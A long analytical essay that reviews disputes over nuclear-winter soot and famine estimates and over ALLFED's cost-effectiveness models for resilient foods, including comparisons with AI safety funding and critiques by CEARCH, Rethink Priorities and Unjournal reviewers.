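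Grilo's estimate is low even compared with Xia's, which implies 54.8 million deaths per Tg for the same amount of soot. He used the most favourable of Xia's cases, in which people eat all the grain now fed to livestock and waste no food at home. He then adjusted it for continued international food trade, and assumed that the cooling from less than 11.3 Tg of soot would kill almost nobody. He thought that rationing, foreign aid and hardier crops, which Xia's team left out, would make up for any excess optimism.

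He also left out deaths from destroyed ports, factories and power systems, and expected this damage to be the main reason for a collapse in trade. His 12.9 million is therefore an estimate of deaths from the cooling alone, and total deaths from hunger would be higher. The effects of the cooling and the damage are hard to separate, as Denkenberger, ALLFED's co-founder, argued in reply. Most of the world's food grows in countries that nobody would bomb, but those countries might stop exporting it because their own harvests had failed in the cold.

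Denkenberger also objected that Grilo had compared a world that adapts to the cooling with one that has not adapted at all, so the benefits of adaptation hid some of the harm from the soot. Extending Grilo's formula down to 5 Tg makes the soot appear to save lives. Grilo answered that he had not meant the formula for such small amounts, but conceded that he was underestimating deaths at that level.

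These objections matter, but accepting them would still leave Grilo's estimate well below Rodriguez's. By Grilo's calculations, dropping the 11.3 Tg threshold and attributing a complete loss of food trade to the cooling would each roughly double the deaths. With no trade and no adaptation, about 25% of people would starve, which is between five and six times Grilo's estimate but only a third of the share in Rodriguez's model. Denkenberger thought 25% could be the expected toll if nobody prepared.

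### Hinge's review and the case for worry

Michael Hinge, an economist at ALLFED, also reviewed the dispute in 2023 and was more worried than Grilo. He argued that nuclear winter would remain a serious threat even if many of the Rutgers-Colorado group's assumptions were too pessimistic. If half the attacks on cities caused firestorms, as one of the two in 1945 did, and the fires had less fuel than that group assumed, 750 explosions might still cool the world by about 3°C. He thought even 250 large weapons used on cities would create a serious risk.

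Grilo replied that this was true only if the Rutgers-Colorado group was right about what firestorms do. In the Los Alamos simulations, firestorms did not send a larger share of their soot into the stratosphere than weaker fires did. This meant that Hinge had reduced the number of firestorms but kept the Rutgers-Colorado group's assumptions about what each one does.

Grilo was right about the Los Alamos result, but the Livermore simulations of intense fires in moist air support Hinge. Grilo excluded those simulations because the Livermore team used the Rutgers-Colorado group's figure for the amount of soot, though he could still have used them to judge how high the soot would rise.

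The two men also disagreed about targets. The Rutgers-Colorado group assumed that attackers would hit the most populous areas first. On that assumption, the first few hundred weapons cause most of the damage, which favours Hinge's case. Grilo doubted the assumption, and a blogger who writes as Bean supported him, arguing that a country with a large arsenal would gain more by destroying industry than by killing as many civilians as possible. But much industry is in cities, so targeting it would reduce the soot without eliminating it.

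### How to average two incompatible models

Grilo's figure for soot per kiloton combines two estimates. He derived 0.0000315 Tg per kiloton from the Los Alamos papers and 0.00215 Tg, 68 times as much, from the Rutgers-Colorado papers. He had already adjusted both to the same fuel load, so differences in fuel don't explain the gap. In the Rutgers-Colorado papers, the fires make about 20 times as much soot, while the share of it that reaches the stratosphere is only about 3 times as large.

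In Grilo's calculation, most of the disagreement is about how much of the fuel burns, though the public argument has been largely about how high smoke rises. The Rutgers-Colorado group assumes that all the fuel burns, whereas much of it was still unburned when the largest Los Alamos simulation ended. Grilo pointed out that the fire in the original Los Alamos simulation was still making soot in its second 20 minutes, so its later emissions might not be negligible.

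He combined the two numbers with a geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. Because one number is 68 times the other, an ordinary average would be much higher. The table below applies several methods to Grilo's large war, in which about 450 weapons hit cities. The death tolls use Xia's results, without Grilo's more optimistic assumptions about food.

| Method | Soot in the stratosphere | Famine deaths implied by Xia's results |
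|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos figure alone | 2.7 Tg | Under 260 million |
| Geometric mean (Grilo's choice) | 22 Tg | 1.2 billion |
| Mean of a skewed distribution between the two figures | 50 Tg | 2.6 billion |
| Ordinary average | 93 Tg | 3.8 billion |
| Rutgers-Colorado figure alone | 183 Tg | More than 5 billion |

The skewed distribution in the third row is lognormal, with a long tail of high values and the two figures as its 5th and 95th percentiles. Grilo considered this method and rejected it because the answer depends too much on which percentiles one picks. If the two figures were the 25th and 75th percentiles instead, the mean would be 16 times higher than even the Rutgers-Colorado figure, which is absurd.

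A geometric mean of the two groups' estimates makes sense if both groups are measuring the same thing and each estimate is as likely to be too high by any given factor as too low by that factor. It then estimates the median, which the true value has a 50% chance of exceeding. But expected deaths depend on the mean, which a small chance of a very large famine can raise far above the median.

Grilo's equal weighting makes less sense if one group is basically right and the other basically wrong. In that case, the sound method is to multiply the deaths estimated under each theory by the chance that the theory is true, then add the results. Grilo calculated that deaths would be 0.121 times his estimate if Los Alamos was right and 8.27 times if the Rutgers-Colorado group was. Giving each a 50% chance raises the expected deaths before 2050 from 12.9 million to about 54 million, or 4.2 times his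 estimate. This method would give 12.9 million only if the Rutgers-Colorado group had about an 11% chance of being right, so his "equal weight" favours Los Alamos far more than it seems to.

Giving each theory a 50% chance is probably wrong too, because both figures are near the ends of the plausible range. The higher figure requires all the fuel to burn and 70% of the soot to reach the stratosphere, while the lower one relies on short simulations in dry air. Both groups could also be partly right, since a fire in a dense city during the monsoon might behave as one group predicts and a fire in a dry suburb as the other does. It would be better to weigh the evidence separately for the fuel load, the share that burns and the share of soot that rises, then multiply the resulting estimates.

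Grilo's average fuel load probably also makes his soot estimate too high. Nearly three-quarters of the weight in that average comes from Indian and Pakistani cities, but those two countries have too few weapons for a war of more than 1,000 explosions. By his own figures, American and Russian cities hold about half as much fuel per square metre as his average. Using their fuel loads would reduce his soot estimate from 22 Tg to about 14 Tg, not far above the level at which he assumed deaths begin. His estimate of famine deaths in a large war would then fall from 392 million to less than 65 million.

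### The chance of the very worst outcomes

Grilo's results for extreme famines depend even more on his assumptions. He put the chance that cooling from a nuclear war would kill half of humanity before 2050 at about 3 in a million. Assuming no adaptation and no food trade raised it to 0.6%, nearly 1,900 times higher. His range for deaths in a large war, from 2 million to 1.45 billion, also depends on a guess about how well societies would cope, which he said he made "out of thin air".

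In a separate analysis, Grilo put the annual risk of human extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion. Experienced forecasters in a tournament had given a risk about 600,000 times higher. Grilo's figure assumes a one-in-a-million chance that humanity would die out if the world produced too little food, which he based on a typical mammal species surviving for a million years. Critics replied that this lifespan describes species in ordinary conditions, not during a global famine. They also argued that the chance of an error in the model must be far greater than 6 in a trillion. Grilo answered that a risk can be both hard to model and extremely small. That is true, but even a one-in-a-million chance that his model had missed a 1% annual risk would add 10,000 in a trillion to his estimate.

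## ALLFED's cost-effectiveness models and their critics

To compare preparing for a famine with other uses of money, ALLFED divides the expected benefit by the cost:

**Good done per dollar = P × H × R ÷ C**

P is the chance of a catastrophe, H the harm if nobody prepared, R the share of that harm averted, and C the cost. ALLFED uses this formula to make two separate claims. In the claim about saving lives in the present generation, H is the number of people who would starve. In the claim about the long-term future, H is the share of humanity's future value that the catastrophe would destroy, for instance if civilization collapsed and never recovered.

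Denkenberger estimated that preparation would save lives in the present generation for $0.20 to $400 each, counting only catastrophes that cut world food production by about 10%. The charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, save a life for about $5,000. If this estimate is right, preparation saves between 12 and 25,000 times as many lives per dollar as those charities do.

The claim about the long-term future is harder to check. Researchers can compare a predicted famine with data on harvests and diets, but nobody has data on how often civilizations recover from a full-scale nuclear war.

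### Denkenberger's 2018 model

Denkenberger set out the long-term claim in *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes* (2018). He compared resilient foods with AI safety (work to stop advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe) because many people who worry about human extinction consider AI safety the top priority. To estimate several inputs, he surveyed 31 researchers who study global catastrophes. Seven answered, including Denkenberger.

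| Input | Full-scale nuclear war | 10% food shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year | Roughly 1% | 3% |
| Share of the long-term future lost (survey) | 17% | 5% |
| Share of that loss averted by ALLFED's work so far (survey) | 4% | 5% |
| Further share averted by spending $100 million (survey) | 17% | 25% |
| Benefit lost because a backup plan might encourage larger arsenals | 4% | 2% |

The 10% shortfalls could come from a regional nuclear war, a large eruption, a crop disease, or bad weather in several farming regions at once. Denkenberger's model drew random values from wide ranges, but multiplying the averages shows roughly how it works. For full-scale war, 1% × 17% × 17% gives about 0.03% of the future's value per year. For the shortfalls, 3% × 5% × 25% gives about 0.04%. Over the 20 years Denkenberger had in mind, $100 million would improve the long-term future by about 1.3%.

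More than half of that benefit comes from the smaller shortfalls, so the result depends only partly on the soot dispute. However, Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher who made his own version of the model, thought that preparing for the smaller shortfalls was worth about a hundredth as much as preparing for full-scale war, which would mean that nearly all the value depends on nuclear war.

Denkenberger found that the next dollar spent on resilient foods would do about 300 times as much good as a dollar spent on AI safety, and that the 100-millionth dollar would do 3 times as much. He was about 95% confident that the next dollar would do more good than one spent on AI safety (his results section says 90%), and 60% confident that the 100-millionth would.

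The gap between 300 and 3 comes from an assumption about diminishing returns. Denkenberger assumed that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the total already spent. A hundredfold drop by the 100-millionth dollar means the field had already spent about $1 million. The figure of 300 therefore mostly reflects how little money the field had received, and it should fall as funding grows.

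A later paper by Denkenberger, Sandberg and two colleagues reported higher confidence. The preprint of *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes* gave 86% confidence that the 100-millionth dollar spent on resilient foods would be more cost-effective than spending on AI safety, and 99% confidence for the next dollar. Sandberg's version of the model gave 95% and 99%. When Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) published the paper in a journal, ALLFED summarized the result as at least 84% confidence. They wrote that reversing the conclusion would require setting the three to five most important inputs to the pessimistic ends of their ranges at the same time. They also warned that errors in the model could be very large, and the percentages don't include these.

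### The chance of war

Denkenberger took his estimate of the probability of nuclear war from a fault-tree analysis by Barrett and colleagues (2013), the near-miss study that also accounts for most of Rodriguez's estimate. A fault tree breaks an accident into steps and multiplies their probabilities. In this one, a false warning alarms the officers on duty, their superiors treat it as a real missile attack, and the country's leaders order a launch. The analysis covered only a war started by mistake between the United States and Russia.

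A reader objected in 2018 that the top of the fault tree's range, 7% a year, would mean a nuclear war about every 14 years, which is hard to reconcile with there having been none since 1945. Denkenberger agreed that taking this record into account would remove the highest values, and noted that Sandberg had done so. Sandberg had started from 72 years without a nuclear war, which gave 1.4% a year, and then lowered this to 0.7%. But Denkenberger kept the fault tree in his own version because he thought the overall conclusion would barely change.

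In December 2021 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz made the same objection more forcefully, and complained that ALLFED had left the error in place after others had pointed it out. To see why the error matters, suppose the annual risk is equally likely to be 7% or 0.1%, which averages 3.55%. At 7%, the chance of 72 years without a war is only about 0.5%, so 72 years of peace strongly favour the lower figure and reduce the average to 0.14%. Future years of peace should lower the estimate further, so a model shouldn't apply today's average to every later year.

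ALLFED replied that this would count the same evidence twice, because Barrett's team had already used the absence of launches to estimate how often a false alarm leads to one. That objection was fair only for the years the team's data covered. ALLFED also argued that the fault tree left out deliberate attacks, accidental explosions that escalate, and wars involving China, all of which would raise the risk.

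ALLFED revised the model anyway. It updated the fault tree to include the years of peace since the data ended, and made the annual risk fall with each further year without a war. In the published paper, the low end of the range for annual risk was 0.0048% by the 49th such year. ALLFED added no risk for deliberate war or for China, to avoid overclaiming. Mowshowitz added a postscript to his article, and ALLFED reported that resilient foods were still highly competitive with AI safety.

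That is plausible with the survey's inputs. Halving the chance of full-scale war in the simple calculation above reduces the total benefit by about a fifth, because most of the benefit comes from the smaller shortfalls. With Sandberg's low value for the smaller shortfalls, the same change would cut the benefit nearly in half.

### How much preparation would help

The share of harm averted may be the weakest input, because it rests on a few people's guesses about projects nobody has carried out. One reader asked how ALLFED's work could already have averted 4% or 5% of the long-term loss when it consisted mostly of papers and workshops. Denkenberger conceded these averages were a little high, but he thought that after a catastrophe, governments might find ALLFED's research online or hear of it from officials ALLFED had met. If they learned that cooperation could feed everyone, they might be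 less likely to fight over food.

In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, Sempere (2021) put his own numbers into Denkenberger's model. He strongly disagreed with ALLFED about the likely cost overruns and about how much its work would help if governments used it. With his inputs, the model gave about a 50% chance, instead of 95%, that the next dollar spent on ALLFED would be more cost-effective than one spent on AI safety. For a $100 million programme, the chance was 15%, though he thought that was too low.

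Sempere didn't trust the 95% figure, but he thought that getting even odds after such heavy changes still made the case for this kind of work fairly solid. He was less sure about ALLFED itself. Some of his colleagues doubted its competence and the quality of its research, and he couldn't find out its budget or number of staff. He wasn't an expert in the field and wanted independent specialists to assess the work.

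The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, later asked three reviewers to assess the published paper. They gave it overall scores of 40, 80 and 65 out of 100. The paper estimated that preparation would cost about $86 million, and the most critical reviewer thought it "prima facie absurd" that this could avert about 40% of the impact of a full-scale nuclear war. To this reviewer, the sum seemed to cover developing the foods but not spreading the knowledge or buying raw materials, and the model seemed to assume that food distribution would survive the war.

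Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues agreed in *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations* (2023) that $86 million was probably too low and said they had since raised their estimate. They explained that the estimate covered only research and planning before a catastrophe, which should make the response afterwards much cheaper than storing food.

The same reviewer doubted that the first dollars could be the most valuable, because money spent on inventing a food might achieve nothing until the invention is complete. The authors answered that early research is cheap and raises the chance of success, and that ALLFED had recently made progress in identifying the best foods. This is a reasonable defence of diminishing returns in general, but it doesn't support the exact curve that produced the figure of 300. The reviewer was surprised that the authors had not tested other curves.

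### The comparison with AI safety

The critical reviewer also objected to using AI safety as the benchmark. A mediocre case for resilient foods would look excellent beside a poor enough case for AI safety, and comparing the two can't show whether either is better than doing nothing. Denkenberger's team responded by calculating that their $100 million programme would be about 10,000 times as cost-effective as the last dollar that Open Philanthropy, a large funder, expected to spend on reducing existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential).

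Their arithmetic was inconsistent. They gave the benefit as 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the future's value per dollar, which is 20% per billion dollars, but converted it to 5% in the same sentence. An absolute figure also doesn't remove the reviewer's underlying concern, because it relies on the same survey. A quarter of the survey's respondents were Sandberg's co-authors, and Sandberg's own version was one person's judgment. The team replied that Sandberg had not seen the survey's values, but acknowledged that researchers in such a small field may influence each other's estimates.

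They accepted two other criticisms but left them for future work. They had not tested the effect of discounting future costs and benefits, a test the reviewer said most economics editors would require. They had also treated nuclear war and AI as independent, although AI might change the chance of nuclear war, and a war might destroy the factories that make AI chips.

The paper's stated aim was to attract new money to resilient foods, not take it from AI safety. But a donor with a fixed budget still has to choose between them.

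### Outside estimates

Marie Buhl, then at Rethink Priorities, estimated that pilot projects to show that people could scale up resilient foods quickly would cost about $260 million for each 0.01 percentage points of existential risk averted. Her 70% interval ran from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. The $260 million estimate met her team's usual standard of $500 million but not its stricter one of $100 million.

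She spent only 15 to 20 hours on this, including revisions after ALLFED's staff commented, and described two of the main inputs as intuition. Her model produced a different result each time she ran it. She took the median of 11 runs after discarding those with a negative result, which probably made the pilots look somewhat better.

Buhl thought ALLFED's estimates were about 100 times as optimistic as hers, largely because they disagreed about the chance that a full-scale nuclear war would lead to existential catastrophe. She put it at 0.12% to 2%, while ALLFED's paper used 1% to 90%. She also left out the 10% shortfalls, which she expected to matter little for existential risk.

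The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH), which looks for promising causes for donors, studied the present generation instead. It measured benefits in DALYs (disability-adjusted life years), each equal to one lost year of healthy life. It first estimated the value of a $23 million pilot study of one resilient food:

- A catastrophe that severely dims the sun would cost 98 billion DALYs, and has a 0.025% chance of happening each year.
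- The pilot would avert 0.66% of this harm, and its benefits would last about 17 years.
- About 87% of the harm would remain avertable after allowing for the time the study takes.

Multiplying these and dividing by the cost gives about 10,000 DALYs per $100,000, or 14 times GiveWell's level. The average depends on a minority of very good outcomes. CEARCH calculated a 53% chance that the pilot would do less good than giving to a GiveWell charity, and an 18% chance that it would do at least ten times as much good. It also expected the estimate to fall with further research, because errors in a cause's favour often help make it look best at first.

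Grilo thought CEARCH had overestimated the chance that a large nuclear war would cause nuclear winter. CEARCH had three estimates, of 60%, 8.96% and 0.0355%, and combined them into 20.2%, which is close to their ordinary average. Grilo preferred to convert them to odds, take the geometric mean, and convert the result back to a probability:

- The odds are 1.5, 0.0984 and 0.000355.
- Their product is 0.0000524, and its cube root is 0.0374.
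- Odds of 0.0374 are equal to a probability of 3.61%.

That is 0.179 times CEARCH's figure, so 14 becomes 2.5. The correction is slightly too large because it also reduces the small part of the danger that comes from volcanoes. Leaving that part unchanged gives about 3.

Grilo noted that geometric methods had worked better on forecasts from Metaculus. CEARCH answered that it had only three estimates, two of them its own, and that concluding nuclear winter was so unlikely would be overconfident when some experts thought it almost inevitable. CEARCH has the better argument. As with the rival soot figures, these estimates can't all be roughly right, so an ordinary average, which gives 23%, suits them. Grilo's method also depends heavily on the smallest estimate. Making that estimate ten times smaller would cut his result from 3.6% to 1.7% but barely change the ordinary average.

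### Why CEARCH came to favour policy

*Resilience to Nuclear & Volcanic Winter* (2024), a later report by CEARCH, recommended persuading governments to plan for a global food shortage. CEARCH had also changed its view of the danger.

| | Food pilot | Policy advocacy |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $23 million | About $1 million |
| Annual chance of a catastrophe | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 400 |
| Most likely cause | Nuclear war | Volcanic eruption |
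| DALYs averted per $100,000 | 10,000 | 24,000 |
| Multiple of GiveWell's level | 14 | About 30 |
| Multiple after Grilo's corrections | 2.5 | About 4 |

The later report counts any event that cools the land by at least 1°C, and most of the expected harm comes from cooling of 1 to 4°C. In that range, the world could still feed itself by eating the grain it now gives to animals, wasting less food, and continuing to trade. Governments control much of this response. New foods would matter mainly in the worst cases, and even then CEARCH expected them to supply only about 19% of the world's calories if trade stopped.

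Advocacy is also cheap. Experts estimated, on average, that two people working for five years would have a 25% chance of achieving a significant policy change in one country. However, nobody knows how much such a change would improve a government's response. CEARCH also warned that preparing for nuclear winter might make countries less reluctant to use nuclear weapons, or that their rivals might see it as preparation for war.

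Hinge replied for ALLFED that CEARCH had underestimated the chance of nuclear war, the number of explosions and the soot. The soot matters most, since the cooling at the 75th percentile of CEARCH's simulated wars rose from 0.66°C to 3°C when it assumed 10% to 100% of the Rutgers-Colorado group's amounts. Hinge also argued that 19% of the world's calories was substantial, because a 1% fall in food output raises prices by about 7%. The 19% excluded crop relocation, which ALLFED counts as a resilient food. CEARCH agreed with Hinge that good policy depends on research, but still thought the next dollar should go to advocacy.

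Grilo cut the policy estimate to about 4 times GiveWell's level. He thought CEARCH expected too many deaths from mild cooling. He estimated that a repeat of the 1815 eruption of Mount Tambora would kill about 0.01% of people today, while CEARCH's model gave an average of about 0.6% for somewhat greater cooling. CEARCH replied that few people in 1815 depended on imported food, so a halt in trade would do far more damage now. This is a good reason not to rely heavily on Tambora, though good policy could prevent a famine caused by export bans.

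### Whether to donate to ALLFED

While working for ALLFED as a contractor, Grilo advised against donating to it. He thought donors should support AI safety if they wanted to reduce existential risk, and GiveWell's funds if they wanted to help people alive today. He guessed ALLFED was roughly as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities, but with much weaker evidence. For donors concerned about nuclear war, he expected preventing explosions to do more good than preparing for the resulting famine. He also estimated that chicken welfare campaigns were over a thousand times as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities, though this comparison depends on how much one values animals' welfare.

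Denkenberger defended ALLFED again in the summer of 2026, in the comments on *Introducing Impact List*, which announced a website that ranks philanthropists by the good their donations do. The site had classed ALLFED as disaster relief. Denkenberger argued that ALLFED belonged closer to AI safety, partly because CEARCH's policy estimate implied a cost of about $170 per life saved, close to the site's figure of $137 for AI safety.

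Those two figures use different definitions of a life. The website counts a life saved as 80 years of healthy life, but CEARCH's $170 figure counts it as only about 40. At 80 years, CEARCH's estimate comes to about $330, or 2.4 times the website's cost for AI safety. CEARCH's estimate also applies to policy advocacy, whereas much of ALLFED's work has been research on new foods. Denkenberger wanted to use the estimate for the whole organization, arguing that ALLFED tries to fund its projects so that an extra dollar does equal good in each.

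He also acknowledged in *Introducing Impact List* that outside analyses found ALLFED's cost-effectiveness closer to that of AI safety than his own papers did. Buhl's estimate supports this. Her figure of $260 million per 0.01 percentage point reduction in existential risk equals $2.6 million per one-in-a-million reduction. For the same reduction, Denkenberger's papers gave a median cost of $2.5 million at the three-billionth dollar spent on AI safety, and the website used $1.2 million.

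Denkenberger thought the comparison had not changed much since 2021. AI safety will probably receive far more than the $3 billion he had assumed, which lowers the value of an extra dollar there. He also thought the war in Ukraine and advances in AI had increased the annual risk of nuclear war. But he accepted that if very advanced AI arrives soon and ends that risk, preparation will have fewer years in which it could help.
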